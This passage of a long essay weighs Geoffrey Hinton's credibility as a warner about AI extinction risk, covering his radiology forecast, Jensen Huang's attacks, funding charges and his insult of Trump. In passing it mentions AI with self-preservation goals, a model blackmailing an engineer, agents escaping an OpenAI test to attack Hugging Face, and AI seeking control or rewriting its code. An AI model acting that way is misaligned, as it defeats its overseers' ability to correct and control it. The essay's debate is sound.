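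Bengio gives much the same warning without claiming that chatbots are conscious. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, as Fortune reported, that machines that are far smarter than people and have "their own preservation goals" would be dangerous because they would be like a competitor to humanity. He has also warned against treating AI as conscious. If people believe that chatbots have feelings, they may want to give them rights, and a society that thinks switching off an AI is like killing it may hesitate to switch off a dangerous one.

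Hinton's and Bengio's positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Hinton hasn't called for chatbots to have a right to survive, and he wants companies to design AI that cares more about people than about itself. He could believe that chatbots are conscious and still agree with Bengio that people must be able to turn them off. But the movement's two most eminent scientists are telling the public different things about what chatbots are, and an opponent can use either against the other.

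### Whether talk of conscious AI changes views of risk

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. It uses "subjective experience" to mean the ability to perceive things and to feel, for instance, pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. Some respondents estimated how likely it was that an AI system with such experience would exist by various dates. The table gives their median answers.

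| Date | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Hinton therefore disagrees sharply with most of his colleagues about whether AI is conscious now, but much less about whether it will be in the future. The averages for 2024, about 12% and 16%, were higher than the medians because a minority thought it fairly likely that conscious AI already existed.

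Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. If Hinton convinced people that chatbots are conscious, many would probably worry more.

But he would first have to convince them. Someone who gives the claim a 5% chance seems at least as likely to take Hinton less seriously as to take the claim more seriously. Respondents did rate technical AI researchers among the most important experts for deciding whether an AI has experiences, along with neuroscientists, psychologists and AI ethicists. Many people might therefore listen to Hinton on the subject, even if a philosopher wouldn't.

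Hinton's claim about chatbot consciousness might help correct the belief that AI needs subjective experience to do certain kinds of work. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no task on the list for which most researchers agreed. People who hold this belief and are sure that chatbots feel nothing may conclude that AI will never be capable enough to threaten anyone. Hinton could correct them more easily by pointing to what AI systems already do than by persuading them that the systems have feelings.

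These figures make Bengio's concern about rights less pressing. Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems that respondents were confident had experiences. Freedom of expression and the vote were among the rights respondents were least willing to grant such systems. They were much more in favour of holding the systems accountable for their actions.

The survey is now two and a half years old, and opinion may have shifted. Big Technology's interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, had also spoken to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who lost his job after making similar claims about a chatbot in 2022. Most people who responded to the clip of Hinton disagreed with him, but Kantrowitz was struck by how many more took the idea seriously than in 2022. One admirer thought Hinton was very likely wrong but did not think less of him for it, seeing the claim as a product of the same willingness to bet against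 the consensus that had made him famous.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of something milder, describing AI as if it were a person. Hinton does this often, as when he spoke of a language model "deciding to blackmail the engineer". The researchers gave people in the United States seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or systems that recommend what to watch and buy. Half read a version that used human terms. For example, it said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

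Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. Hou and colleagues compared how much opinions changed in each group using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human terms on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI. For language models alone, the result for fear of losing control was inconclusive.

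Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about its effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. The evidence that they became more worried about losing control was also inconclusive, even though that outcome is the closest to the extinction warning. With so few readers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

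Campaigners probably don't need to worry about using verbs such as "think" and "decide", at least in a single article. But the experiment doesn't show whether Hinton is right to keep quiet about consciousness, because no article claimed that AI was conscious and none came from a famous scientist whose credibility could suffer. His fear that the claim puts people off is plausible but untested.

### The radiologists

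Hinton's best-known failed forecast dates from November 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five or ten years, according to Sina's Chinese news report *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). Critics usually omit the ten-year figure. OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts* gives the deadline as five years and specifies that AI would outperform radiologists at image recognition.

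Radiologists are still in demand, although Hinton advised against training more of them in 2016. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there are now more radiologists than in 2016. There is still a shortage, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*, although AI is now used in nearly every part of the field.

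Hinton admits the mistake, but his account of it has changed. In July 2025 he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that he had been talking only about interpreting images. He said he had expected AI to interpret most of them within about five years, with radiologists checking the results, and had never meant that radiologists would no longer be needed to advise patients. He thought his timing was off "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession was. When Thompson calculated that this meant 2031, Hinton declined to give such an exact date again.

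The clarification is hard to reconcile with the original advice, because if radiologists were going to keep most of their other work, hospitals would still have needed to train some.

He gave a better explanation in June 2026, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use more of it when it gets cheaper. AI helps radiologists read scans faster, which makes each scan cheaper, so hospitals order more. He also admitted he hadn't known enough about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and spent his days interpreting scans without talking to anyone.

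Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and said that US regulators had approved about a hundred systems to read them. But he no longer claims to know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) challenges Hinton's forecast by pointing to a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but this shortage fits Hinton's new explanation rather well. Technicians operate the scanners, and radiologists interpret the results. If AI makes reading scans cheaper and hospitals order more of them, they will need more technicians.

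Hinton told the interviewer that he hadn't considered the remark a public statement because it was "just a lecture at a hospital". In 2016 he wasn't yet warning the public about extinction, and few people outside the field would have cared. An eminent spokesperson's record includes what they said before anyone thought of them as a spokesperson.

Hinton has since made a similar forecast. In the same interview, he said that call centres don't have elastic demand and that AI will replace all of their workers. The interviewer objected that when AI handles simple requests such as password resets, companies may let their staff spend longer on difficult ones. Hinton may be right about the trend, but because he said "all", a few thriving call centres in 2036 would let his critics cite a second failed forecast alongside the one about radiology.

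### Huang's attack and Hinton's answer

Huang and Bolt (2026) both used the forecast to argue against fears of AI. Bolt's article, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, appeared in the conservative outlet Townhall on 10 September. Huang's argument got more attention because he made it on the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein's programme, published on 23 September, a week after Hinton had briefed senators.

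When Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of the risk, Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific, according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang mentioned the radiologists and called it irresponsible of Hinton to say such things. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said. "Enough predictions."

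Huang is right that the estimate isn't a scientific measurement, and Hinton agrees. In 2025 Hinton called such numbers "just gut feelings", and in August 2026 he told CNN that they were a "wild guess" because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a probability.

The estimate also changes from one report to the next. Lichtenberg gives it as a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years, while Scribner gives the same range for societal collapse, with no date. Thompson put it to Hinton as a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, and Hinton answered "more or less, yes". These are different claims, since a society can collapse without everyone dying. Even for the same outcome, 20% in 20 years implies a risk of about 1.1% a year, roughly three times the annual risk implied by 10% in 30 years. The public can learn little more from such a rough guess than that Hinton thinks the danger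 is far from negligible.

Hinton answered Huang in the *Guardian* on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Constantin quotes him as saying that people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

The comparison shows that even an unlikely danger can determine what a sensible person does. But it doesn't answer Huang's complaint about where the 10% comes from, because there are no past cases from which to estimate how often superintelligent machines would wipe out humanity, as a bus company could estimate its crash rate from past crashes. The comparison also suggests abandoning AI, while Hinton is asking only for independent tests and regulation. A passenger can wait for another bus, but the world would give up a great deal by abandoning AI.

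Huang sees "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. His estimate has no more scientific basis than Hinton's, and it is much more confident. Someone who thinks the evidence is too thin for a forecast should be unsure, not certain that nothing will happen.

They disagree less in practice than their dispute over numbers suggests. In the interview with Klein, Huang supported outside safety auditors and said that companies shouldn't release products they can't control, and that if AI laboratories couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Lawmakers could require independent testing without deciding whether the risk of extinction is 20% or zero.

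### How soon Hinton expects superintelligence

Hinton thinks he underestimated how soon AI would become smarter than people, the largest question he has made forecasts about. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had long thought this was 30 to 50 years away or even further, and that he had changed his mind. That month he put it at 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. His opponents therefore can't discount his warnings on the grounds that he always exaggerates the speed of AI.

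AI has also moved faster than Hinton expected since then, according to Mind Revolution. In July 2025 he said his "big fear" was that superintelligence would arrive in 2029, the date the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted long before. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to the alien beings they were creating.

Some of his recent statements are more cautious. He told the audience in New York in May 2026 that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade, though progress in mathematics since then suggests it will happen sooner. He thought AI might not match Einstein in the next few years but probably would within 20 years. That estimate is somewhat at odds with his fear of superintelligence in 2029, although fearing something isn't quite the same as forecasting it.

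Hinton's short deadlines are a risk for the movement. If AI is still no better than people at many things in 2029, his opponents will quote that date as they now quote his advice about radiologists. His remark that Congress might have only a year left could be proved wrong even sooner. Hinton has compared predicting AI to looking into fog, because people can see the next year or two clearly but nothing beyond. He would give his critics fewer predictions to quote against him if he kept to that view and stopped naming years.

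### What the radiology forecast says about the risk of extinction

Huang infers that because Hinton was wrong about radiologists, people should ignore what he says about extinction. Huang's dismissal of "all" Hinton's predictions is easy to refute, since Hinton's bet on neural networks succeeded. Hinton also points out that a few years ago people dismissed rogue AI agents that communicate with one another as science fiction, and they now exist. There seems to be no complete, scored list of his predictions, but even a short list includes both successes and failures.

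| Forecast | When he made it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI will beat radiologists within five or ten years, so stop training them | 2016 | Wrong about the job; AI reads more scans, but later than he expected |
| AI smarter than people is 30 to 50 years away | Before 2023 | Undecided, but he now thinks it was far too slow |
| AI will outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade | 2026 | Undecided, but probably too slow |
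| AI will replace all call-centre workers | 2026 | Undecided |
| A 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity | Several times | No outcome can confirm it in time to be useful |

Hinton's forecasting mistakes go in both directions. A listener should conclude that he is bad at predicting dates, which makes the future more uncertain but no safer, since AI could arrive sooner than he expects as well as later.

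Some of Hinton's forecasts are also easier to disprove than others. His advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if he was nearly certain, and it came with a deadline, so it could be proved wrong once the deadline passed. But humanity's survival until 2050 wouldn't refute a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction by then.

The radiology forecast gives people some reason to lower Hinton's estimate. If they divide it by three, the factor he chose for his error about scans, the risk falls from 10–20% to roughly 3–7%, which is still more than most people would accept when boarding a bus. If they instead assume that he is right about the danger but wrong by the same factor about its timing, a 20% risk within 20 years becomes a 20% risk within 60. The factor of three is arbitrary, but no plausible correction for one bad forecast would bring the risk close to zero.

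The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a blog post written after the podcast, makes a better argument than Huang's. It argues that Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he had never asked what they do all day, and suggests that he may be making the same mistake about extinction. A catastrophe needs a long chain of causes in the physical world, and an expert on one link isn't an expert on the whole chain. American investigators send specialists from many fields to examine a plane crash. The post would similarly have virologists assess engineered viruses and nuclear experts assess nuclear weapons.

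This criticism, a version of the epistemic trespassing charge, fits Hinton's own account of his error. He understood that machines would learn to read images but misjudged how hospitals would use them. Similarly, he could be right about how capable AI will become but wrong about how easily it could kill everyone.

The blog post's author recommends a study of extinction risk by the research organisation RAND, whose researchers consulted specialists in biotechnology, nuclear weapons, climate change and risk analysis. They deliberately left out AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting what AI will be able to do, and instead asked what abilities it would need to cause extinction. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves open whether AI will acquire those abilities, which is the part of the question Hinton knows most about.

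Replacing radiologists also differs from escaping human control. Hospitals could keep their radiologists because people decided how to use the technology, and cautious doctors and patients who wanted more scans influenced those decisions. Hinton warns that people might lose the power to make such decisions about AI. Human caution would still help before then, for instance if governments refused to let companies release untested models, but the survival of radiology is poor evidence that it would help afterwards.

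Klein had made the attack on Hinton's record easier. According to The Observation Deck, Klein repeatedly appealed to the authority of AI experts and asked how Huang could disagree with pioneers such as Hinton. An opponent can fairly answer that question by pointing to a pioneer's mistakes. If Klein had put the argument about subgoals to Huang without mentioning Hinton, Hinton's mistake about radiologists would have been irrelevant.

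## Attacks on age, motives and politics

Huang's complaint about the radiologists at least concerned forecasts. Other attacks on people who warn about AI concern their age, who pays them or their opinion of Donald Trump. Whether such an attack is fair depends on what the person giving the warning wants the public to accept. Facts about Hinton's life can't refute his argument about subgoals, but people who take his estimate of the risk on trust may reasonably ask about him.

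### Whether Hinton is too old

Hinton, born on 6 December 1947, was 78 in the autumn of 2026. It is hard to find a named critic who has said in print that he no longer understands the technology, although an opponent could easily make that claim. Anonymous commenters are probably less restrained, but they are poor evidence of how influential opponents argue.

LeCun, for instance, disagrees with Hinton about what the systems can do. In May 2026 he appeared on an episode of the technology podcast Unsupervised Learning, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), whose full title ends with "Why Hinton is Wrong". He argued that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are useful products but won't lead to human-level intelligence, because they can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions. If he is right, Hinton's argument doesn't apply to these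 models, since working out subgoals is a kind of planning. Two months later AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, which counts against the view that such systems can't plan at all. Still, LeCun's objection would be a good one if it were true, and it doesn't depend on Hinton's age.

People who have met Hinton recently don't describe someone in decline. The interviewer for *New Heroes* (National Academies, 2026) visited him at home in Toronto in May 2026 and found him quick, funny and full of stories. He briefed senators in September. In October he spoke at a science festival in Tenerife, where Alpañés (2026) reported on him for *El País* in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. In November he gave Channel 4 News the interview reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

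A lively talker can still be out of date. The more serious charge concerns Hinton's retirement rather than his age. He left Google in 2023, and AI companies now have models that they haven't released. Amodei can see what Anthropic's newest system does before anyone outside the company, whereas Hinton has to rely on published research and what people tell him, as does a 35-year-old professor with no ties to a company. This lack of access matters most when Hinton says how many years are left, since that depends on how good the unreleased models are, and much less for his argument about subgoals, which he could have made in much the same form ten years ago.

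Hinton's age also does not explain his best-known mistake, his forecast about radiologists. He was 68 and working at Google when he made it, and a younger computer scientist could easily have known as little about radiologists' work.

### What company heads stand to gain

Charges of hidden motives are far easier to find. Huang told CBS in a September 2026 interview that talk of the end of the world made no sense to him, given who was doing the talking, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Hong reported that Huang also said he didn't know what their motives were.

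This is a weak inference. If Huang can't see why Amodei would warn about his own product, Amodei may have a secret reason, but he may also believe what he says. Huang also made the more specific suggestion that the company heads want relief from existing laws, not more laws. That can be checked against their proposals. According to Hong, Amodei has proposed independent safety evaluators and international cooperation. Neither would exempt a company from existing law, although a bill that set up such evaluators could also protect companies from lawsuits once they had passed the tests. Huang's advice to "read between the lines" is therefore sensible for anyone studying a bill, but it is no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

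Huang also has a financial interest. Demand for Nvidia's chips has made it the most valuable company in the world, and slower AI development would probably mean fewer sales. Anyone who rejects Amodei's warning because Amodei has something to gain should, for the same reason, reject Huang's assurance that the chance of doomsday is zero. The public would then have to judge the arguments instead of relying on either man's word.

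A related charge is regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write rules that suit it and burden its rivals. LeCun has made this charge for years, and ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?* quotes him calling existential fears "fear mongering" designed to "perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also used the phrase "regulatory capture" about legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026. Under Amodei's plan, developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks and accept outside testing. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

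Sacks has a point worth investigating. A company as large as Anthropic can afford the lawyers and testers that such rules require, and a newcomer may not be able to. A compulsory wait could also help whichever company is ahead, since its rivals would have to wait too. But the rules would restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and if the leader must pause for three months, rivals not yet subject to the pause have time to catch up. Which effect is larger depends on details such as how big a developer must be before the rules apply and who chooses the testers.

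Even if Sacks were right about the plan, the public would learn very little from this about the danger. A lock manufacturer that lobbies for stricter building codes would profit from them, but burglars still exist. "Regulatory capture" is an objection to a particular remedy. People who hear it as an objection to the warning are mistaken, and Sacks's side has no reason to correct them.

Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Kennedy wrote that Anthropic's new shareholders can't complain that Amodei, whom he calls "Doomer Dario", didn't warn them. Perhaps the warnings made the company more attractive to them, or perhaps they ignored the warnings. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to mention everything that might go wrong, so its warnings to investors aren't very good evidence of what its chief executive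 privately believes.

Questions about conflicts of interest are fair, because Amodei and Altman gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what governments and customers believe about AI. With independent testing, people would need to trust the company heads less.

### A retired professor's motives

Hinton has no AI model to sell and no competitors to burden. Huang spoke of ulterior reasons among AI leaders in general, but when he attacked Hinton by name in his interview with Klein, he cited the failed forecasts. He may have thought the forecasts were a better argument, but it would also have been hard to say what Hinton had to gain.

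Hinton may have motives other than money. He may enjoy the attention, or he may feel guilty. Alpañés writes that Hinton regrets his life's work to some extent, and that he used to justify it with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's remark that people go ahead with anything "technically sweet". Guilt could lead him to exaggerate the harm he has done. Vanity could too, since saying that his invention might end the world implies that it was very important. But these are guesses about his psychology, and people could make similar ones about almost anyone who speaks out against a former employer or cause, so a listener shouldn't give them much weight.

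A better criticism concerns his silence while he worked at Google. Several of the company's AI ethics researchers lost their jobs after publishing a paper on the harm AI does to marginalised groups, and employees walked out over contracts with the US Department of Defense. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian news site The Logic, reports that some of his former colleagues were outraged in 2023 because he hadn't spoken up on either occasion. They had reason to question his claim to be a whistleblower. Their complaint is irrelevant to whether AI will escape human control, but it can still reduce support for the movement, because people who worry about the harm AI already does are among those most likely to favour regulating it.

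Hinton could also make the charge of ulterior motives more plausible by associating himself too closely with a company. He told Channel 4 News that he was pleased Anthropic was warning about its own technology. He has good reason to be pleased, but critics who think the warnings are a commercial strategy can now add that Hinton approves of the strategy.

### Who pays for the warnings

Brownell's investigation, the most detailed attempt to trace the movement's funding, describes the open letters of 2023 as part of a coordinated and well-funded effort to convince lawmakers and the public that AI threatens humanity's existence. The Future of Life Institute published a letter in March calling for a pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction in May. Both organizations had received money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly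 by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had also given US$30 million to OpenAI and was paying the salaries of technology fellows who worked in the US Senate.

The article begins with an email that Tegmark sent in May 2023 to Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico. Under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", Tegmark asked him to sign the statement on extinction. Brena had signed the March letter because he worried about lost jobs and companies taking people's data without consent. But he thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science and felt "something was off" about the new statement, so he didn't sign it.

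The email is unusually direct evidence of how organisers used the famous names. It invited Brena, a scientist, to join Hinton before describing what he would be agreeing with. Anyone who accepted mainly because of the names added little independent evidence that the statement was true. Brena's refusal shows that the approach didn't work on everyone, but a single case can't show how often it worked.

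Any letter with hundreds of signatures needs someone to organise it, so coordination isn't suspicious in itself. Bengio told Brownell that he wasn't affiliated with either organisation and didn't consider himself an effective altruist. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said the institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Hinton didn't respond, and Brownell found no money going to him.

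The question of funding applies more to Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley received money from Open Philanthropy. But a funder worried about AI will naturally support researchers who already share that worry, so the grants needn't have changed Russell's mind. Brownell also notes that one of Russell's books was a turning point for Bengio. If the money influenced Bengio at all, it probably did so through ideas he could judge for himself.

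Grants may have more effect on people at the start of their careers. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that academics are "always craving funding" and that the amount available had probably influenced junior researchers' choices. Goldman worried about this kind of field-wide bias. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada, received grants of US$87,000 and US$17,000 from a fund linked to effective altruism. He agreed that it was "entirely valid to question the motives of people", but described most of the effective altruists he had met as "well-meaning nerds".

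The harshest critic in the article is Richard Sutton, another AI pioneer, who works in Canada. He refused when Bengio asked him to sign the March letter. He had read books by Yudkowsky, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and said, "I look for it, and I do not see an argument." He saw only people "using all the levers to generate fear", and was extremely disappointed in Bengio and Hinton for joining them.

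Sutton criticizes the claim and also guesses at motives. He had done the reading, so his opinion that the scenarios are implausible deserves attention. But saying that there is no argument is an exaggeration, since Hinton's reasoning about subgoals is one, whether or not it is any good. And people who sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone would also try to frighten the public, so doing so is not evidence of bad faith.

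Brownell's article is three years old, and the movement's finances may be quite different now. Critics will probably keep making the charge even if the details change, because campaigns against a rich industry need donors, and the donors who care most about AI often made their money in technology. Musk, for example, has given a significant amount to the Future of Life Institute and also owns an AI company.

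In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun also calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and says they are making some teenagers depressed. If so, campaigners should think about how they talk to teenagers. But a frightening claim may still be true, so LeCun needs a separate argument that this one is false, which he also tries to give.

### "A corrupt, senile felon"

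The *Guardian* published its interview with Hinton on 13 October 2026, the day he and about 400 others called for an international body to oversee dangerous AI systems. He called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" in the interview, but much of what he said was about regulation. Trump had suggested that the AI industry could regulate itself, and Hinton answered that oil and asbestos companies would have liked to regulate themselves too. He asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on cigarette packets, in tiny dark grey print on black.

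Trump had recently decided that the United States would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Scribner's *Trump* (2026), published by Axios five days before the interview, reports that the president had called anyone who says "AI" "THE ENEMY!", although the White House was still using the term. Hinton objected that superintelligence has had a clear meaning for at least 20 years, and that renaming a machine doesn't make it smarter. He concluded that Trump understands "almost nothing" about AI. This was a blunt remark about a president, but it was about AI, and Hinton was right about the term.

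Headlines gave Hinton's insult to Trump more prominence than his argument. The media news site Mediaite published *‘Godfather of AI’ Shreds Trump in New Interview as ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (Boniello, 2026), and Common Dreams published *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026). AlterNet, which like Common Dreams has a left-wing readership, published *Nobel scientist calls Trump 'senile felon' and spots a troubling flaw* (Yemi, 2026). A reader who saw only these headlines would not learn that Hinton thinks AI might wipe out humanity.

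Other outlets varied in how prominently they placed the insult. IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) led with the criticism of Trump's understanding, and its subheading mentioned Hinton's warning that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Constantin put the "alien beings" in the headline and left the insult until near the end. The same evening, The Stochastic Parrot, a site whose articles are written by AI models, compared six outlets' coverage in *Hinton's insult reached five mastheads. His argument reached fewer* (2026). It found the insult in all five articles about the interview, but the comparison with oil and asbestos in only three and the open letter in only two. The sixth article, by Reuters, was about the letter and didn't mention the insult.

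Six articles are a small sample, and the machine-written count needs some caution, although the headlines support it. The outlets that led with the insult still gave the danger some coverage. Boniello quoted Hinton's comparison with the bus, and Common Dreams mentioned extinction in its summary. The insult may have brought the warning to people who wouldn't have opened an article about AI. But readers of Common Dreams and AlterNet mostly disliked Trump already, so any extra attention came largely from his opponents.

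The timing was also unfortunate for the letter's other signatories. A Republican could support their proposals as easily as a Democrat could, but Constantin's article covered the letter and the insult together. The other signatories hadn't insulted anyone, and most of them probably didn't know the interview would appear that day.

There is no sign of a published reply from the White House or any Republican legislator. Perhaps they didn't notice, or thought a reply would give Hinton more publicity. The insult could do little harm to Hinton's standing with Trump himself, who was already calling warnings of extinction a "hoax" a month earlier, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). But the same article describes an administration divided over whether to rein in AI, and Hinton has made things harder for the officials who want to. They can still argue for independent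 testing, but they would be unwise to quote him. Zhang's experiment with *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden suggests that many Republican voters will also trust Hinton less.

The word "senile" was a particularly poor choice. "Felon" refers to a criminal conviction in New York in 2024, and "corrupt" is a political judgement that Hinton has as much right to make as anyone, but "senile" is a medical judgement that he isn't qualified to make from a distance. Hinton, who is 78, was also attacking a man of 80 for his age. Hinton's opponents have mostly not attacked his age, but he will find it difficult to object if they start.

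Hinton had criticised Trump before, on a subject he knew better. In June 2026 he told *Scientific American* that American science was in a dire state because Trump was doing everything he could to undermine it. He argued that revolutionary ideas usually come from graduate students in well-informed groups at leading universities, and that the government was attacking those universities and keeping foreign students away. In 2012 he and two of his students had built AlexNet, an image recognition system that was one of the breakthroughs that started the current AI boom. Republicans may have disliked the interview just as much, but they could have answered it with facts about visas and research budgets.

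A week after the *Guardian* interview, at the festival in Tenerife, Hinton warned of a "fascist drift" in Silicon Valley and said that a Trump victory in the midterm elections would mean the end of American democracy. *El País* put these remarks in its subheading and took its headline from his statement that he is not a "doomer".

### Whether experts should stay out of politics

ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. In early 2026 one of its staff, a physicist who used to do technical research on AI safety, published advice for experts who speak in public about the danger. The advice was to act as professionals, whose audience values what they know, rather than as influencers, whose audience values them as people. A professional asked about an unrelated political subject can say that it is outside their expertise, and most listeners will respect that. Politicians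 don't have that option, which the physicist considers one of the miseries of their job.

The staff member illustrated this with an invented controversy about an Alpine worm. An expert who denounces the worm will put off everyone who likes it and is unlikely to change anyone's mind, because people get their opinions on worms elsewhere. When the AI industry talks to politicians who support the worm, it can then remind them of the expert's remark instead of answering the expert's warnings. If the expert is famous enough, opponents can describe the whole movement as anti-worm. They will also search hours of old podcasts for such a remark, so an apology won't make it go away.

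In a public conversation with Bernie Sanders, Hinton argued that an AI could do great harm just by talking to people. His example was that someone who wants to invade the Capitol needn't go there if they can persuade others to do it. The audience laughed a little, and after a long silence Sanders, who presumably agreed with him about Trump, changed the subject. Hinton's point matters to the extinction warning because a system that can persuade people may not need a body. But if he had used a cult leader or a con artist as his example, a Republican campaigner could have repeated it.

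Several readers of the advice disagreed. One argued that staying silent doesn't hide an expert's politics, because people are very good at guessing which side someone is on. Vraga and colleagues' experiment with warnings about risks gives this some support. This reader thought experts should state their opinions openly and keep them separate from their findings. During the pandemic, for instance, a doctor could have said that outdoor gatherings are less risky than indoor ones, and added, as a personal view, that a particular protest was worth the risk.

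The same reader doubted that careful neutrality still works, since experts who keep to their own field have lost a lot of influence. Another reader blamed that loss on experts who hadn't kept to their field, such as doctors who excused crowds at protests for social justice while telling everyone else to stay at home. Both could be right about different experts. A third reader thought the choice between professionals and influencers hardly matters, because people mostly change their minds when several of their friends do.

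One reader defended the advice by mentioning that more than 100 British politicians have signed ControlAI's statement on the risk of extinction. That is an impressive number for a small group with an alarming message. But the method may not work as well in the United States, where opinion on most subjects divides more sharply by party, and nobody knows how many politicians would have signed if ControlAI's staff had been ruder about them.

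The most difficult objection is that AI safety may become partisan whatever the experts say. On the day the advice appeared, Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Defense Department, was in a public dispute with Anthropic over its refusal to lift safeguards on its technology, and he named effective altruism as an enemy. A defender of the advice replied that this is what happens when experts stray into partisan politics, but an AI company can hardly avoid the subject of safeguards on its own products.

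Hinton has the same difficulty. He wants governments to regulate AI, and President Trump would have to agree, so Hinton can't explain what he wants without criticising Trump's policy. When another reader asked what experts should do in such cases, the staff member suggested they show that they understand each side's position before explaining how the danger relates to it. Hinton's question about cigarette packets was harsher than this approach, but anyone in either party who wants AI companies to accept outside testing could repeat it, though not the word "senile".

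## Changes of message, departures and succession

People who take their view of AI from Geoffrey Hinton have had to revise it several times since 2023. He has changed his mind about whether anyone can prevent a catastrophe and about what governments should do, and in October 2026 a newspaper headline put his estimate of the risk at a tenth of what he had told the BBC six weeks earlier. Most of his statements are consistent once his reasons are clear, but the people who rely most on his reputation are the least likely to know them. They will also need someone else to listen to when he stops speaking publicly.

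### From no solution to two possible ones

In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he wished he had a simple solution to push, but "I'm not sure there is a solution" (Courthouse News, *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*). Later that year he told *60 Minutes* that he couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety, a remark that Fortune (2024) repeated when he won the Nobel Prize. People he persuaded in 2023 therefore had very little to ask politicians for.

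Two years later, Hinton proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that AI systems will try to get more control, and that a mother with her baby is the one familiar case of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one direct it. He had no method for building such instincts.

By June 2026, Hinton was describing himself as more optimistic than a year or two before. He said so in the Big Technology podcast interview in which he also called chatbots conscious. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety* gives two reasons. He thinks it might be possible to design AI that cares about people, or to use Bengio's idea of an oracle-like AI that can make predictions but can't act.

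Four months later he questioned the first of these. At the festival in Tenerife he again urged developers to build concern for people into AI, but wondered whether that concern would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. This is a serious problem for the comparison with mothers, who can't edit their instincts.

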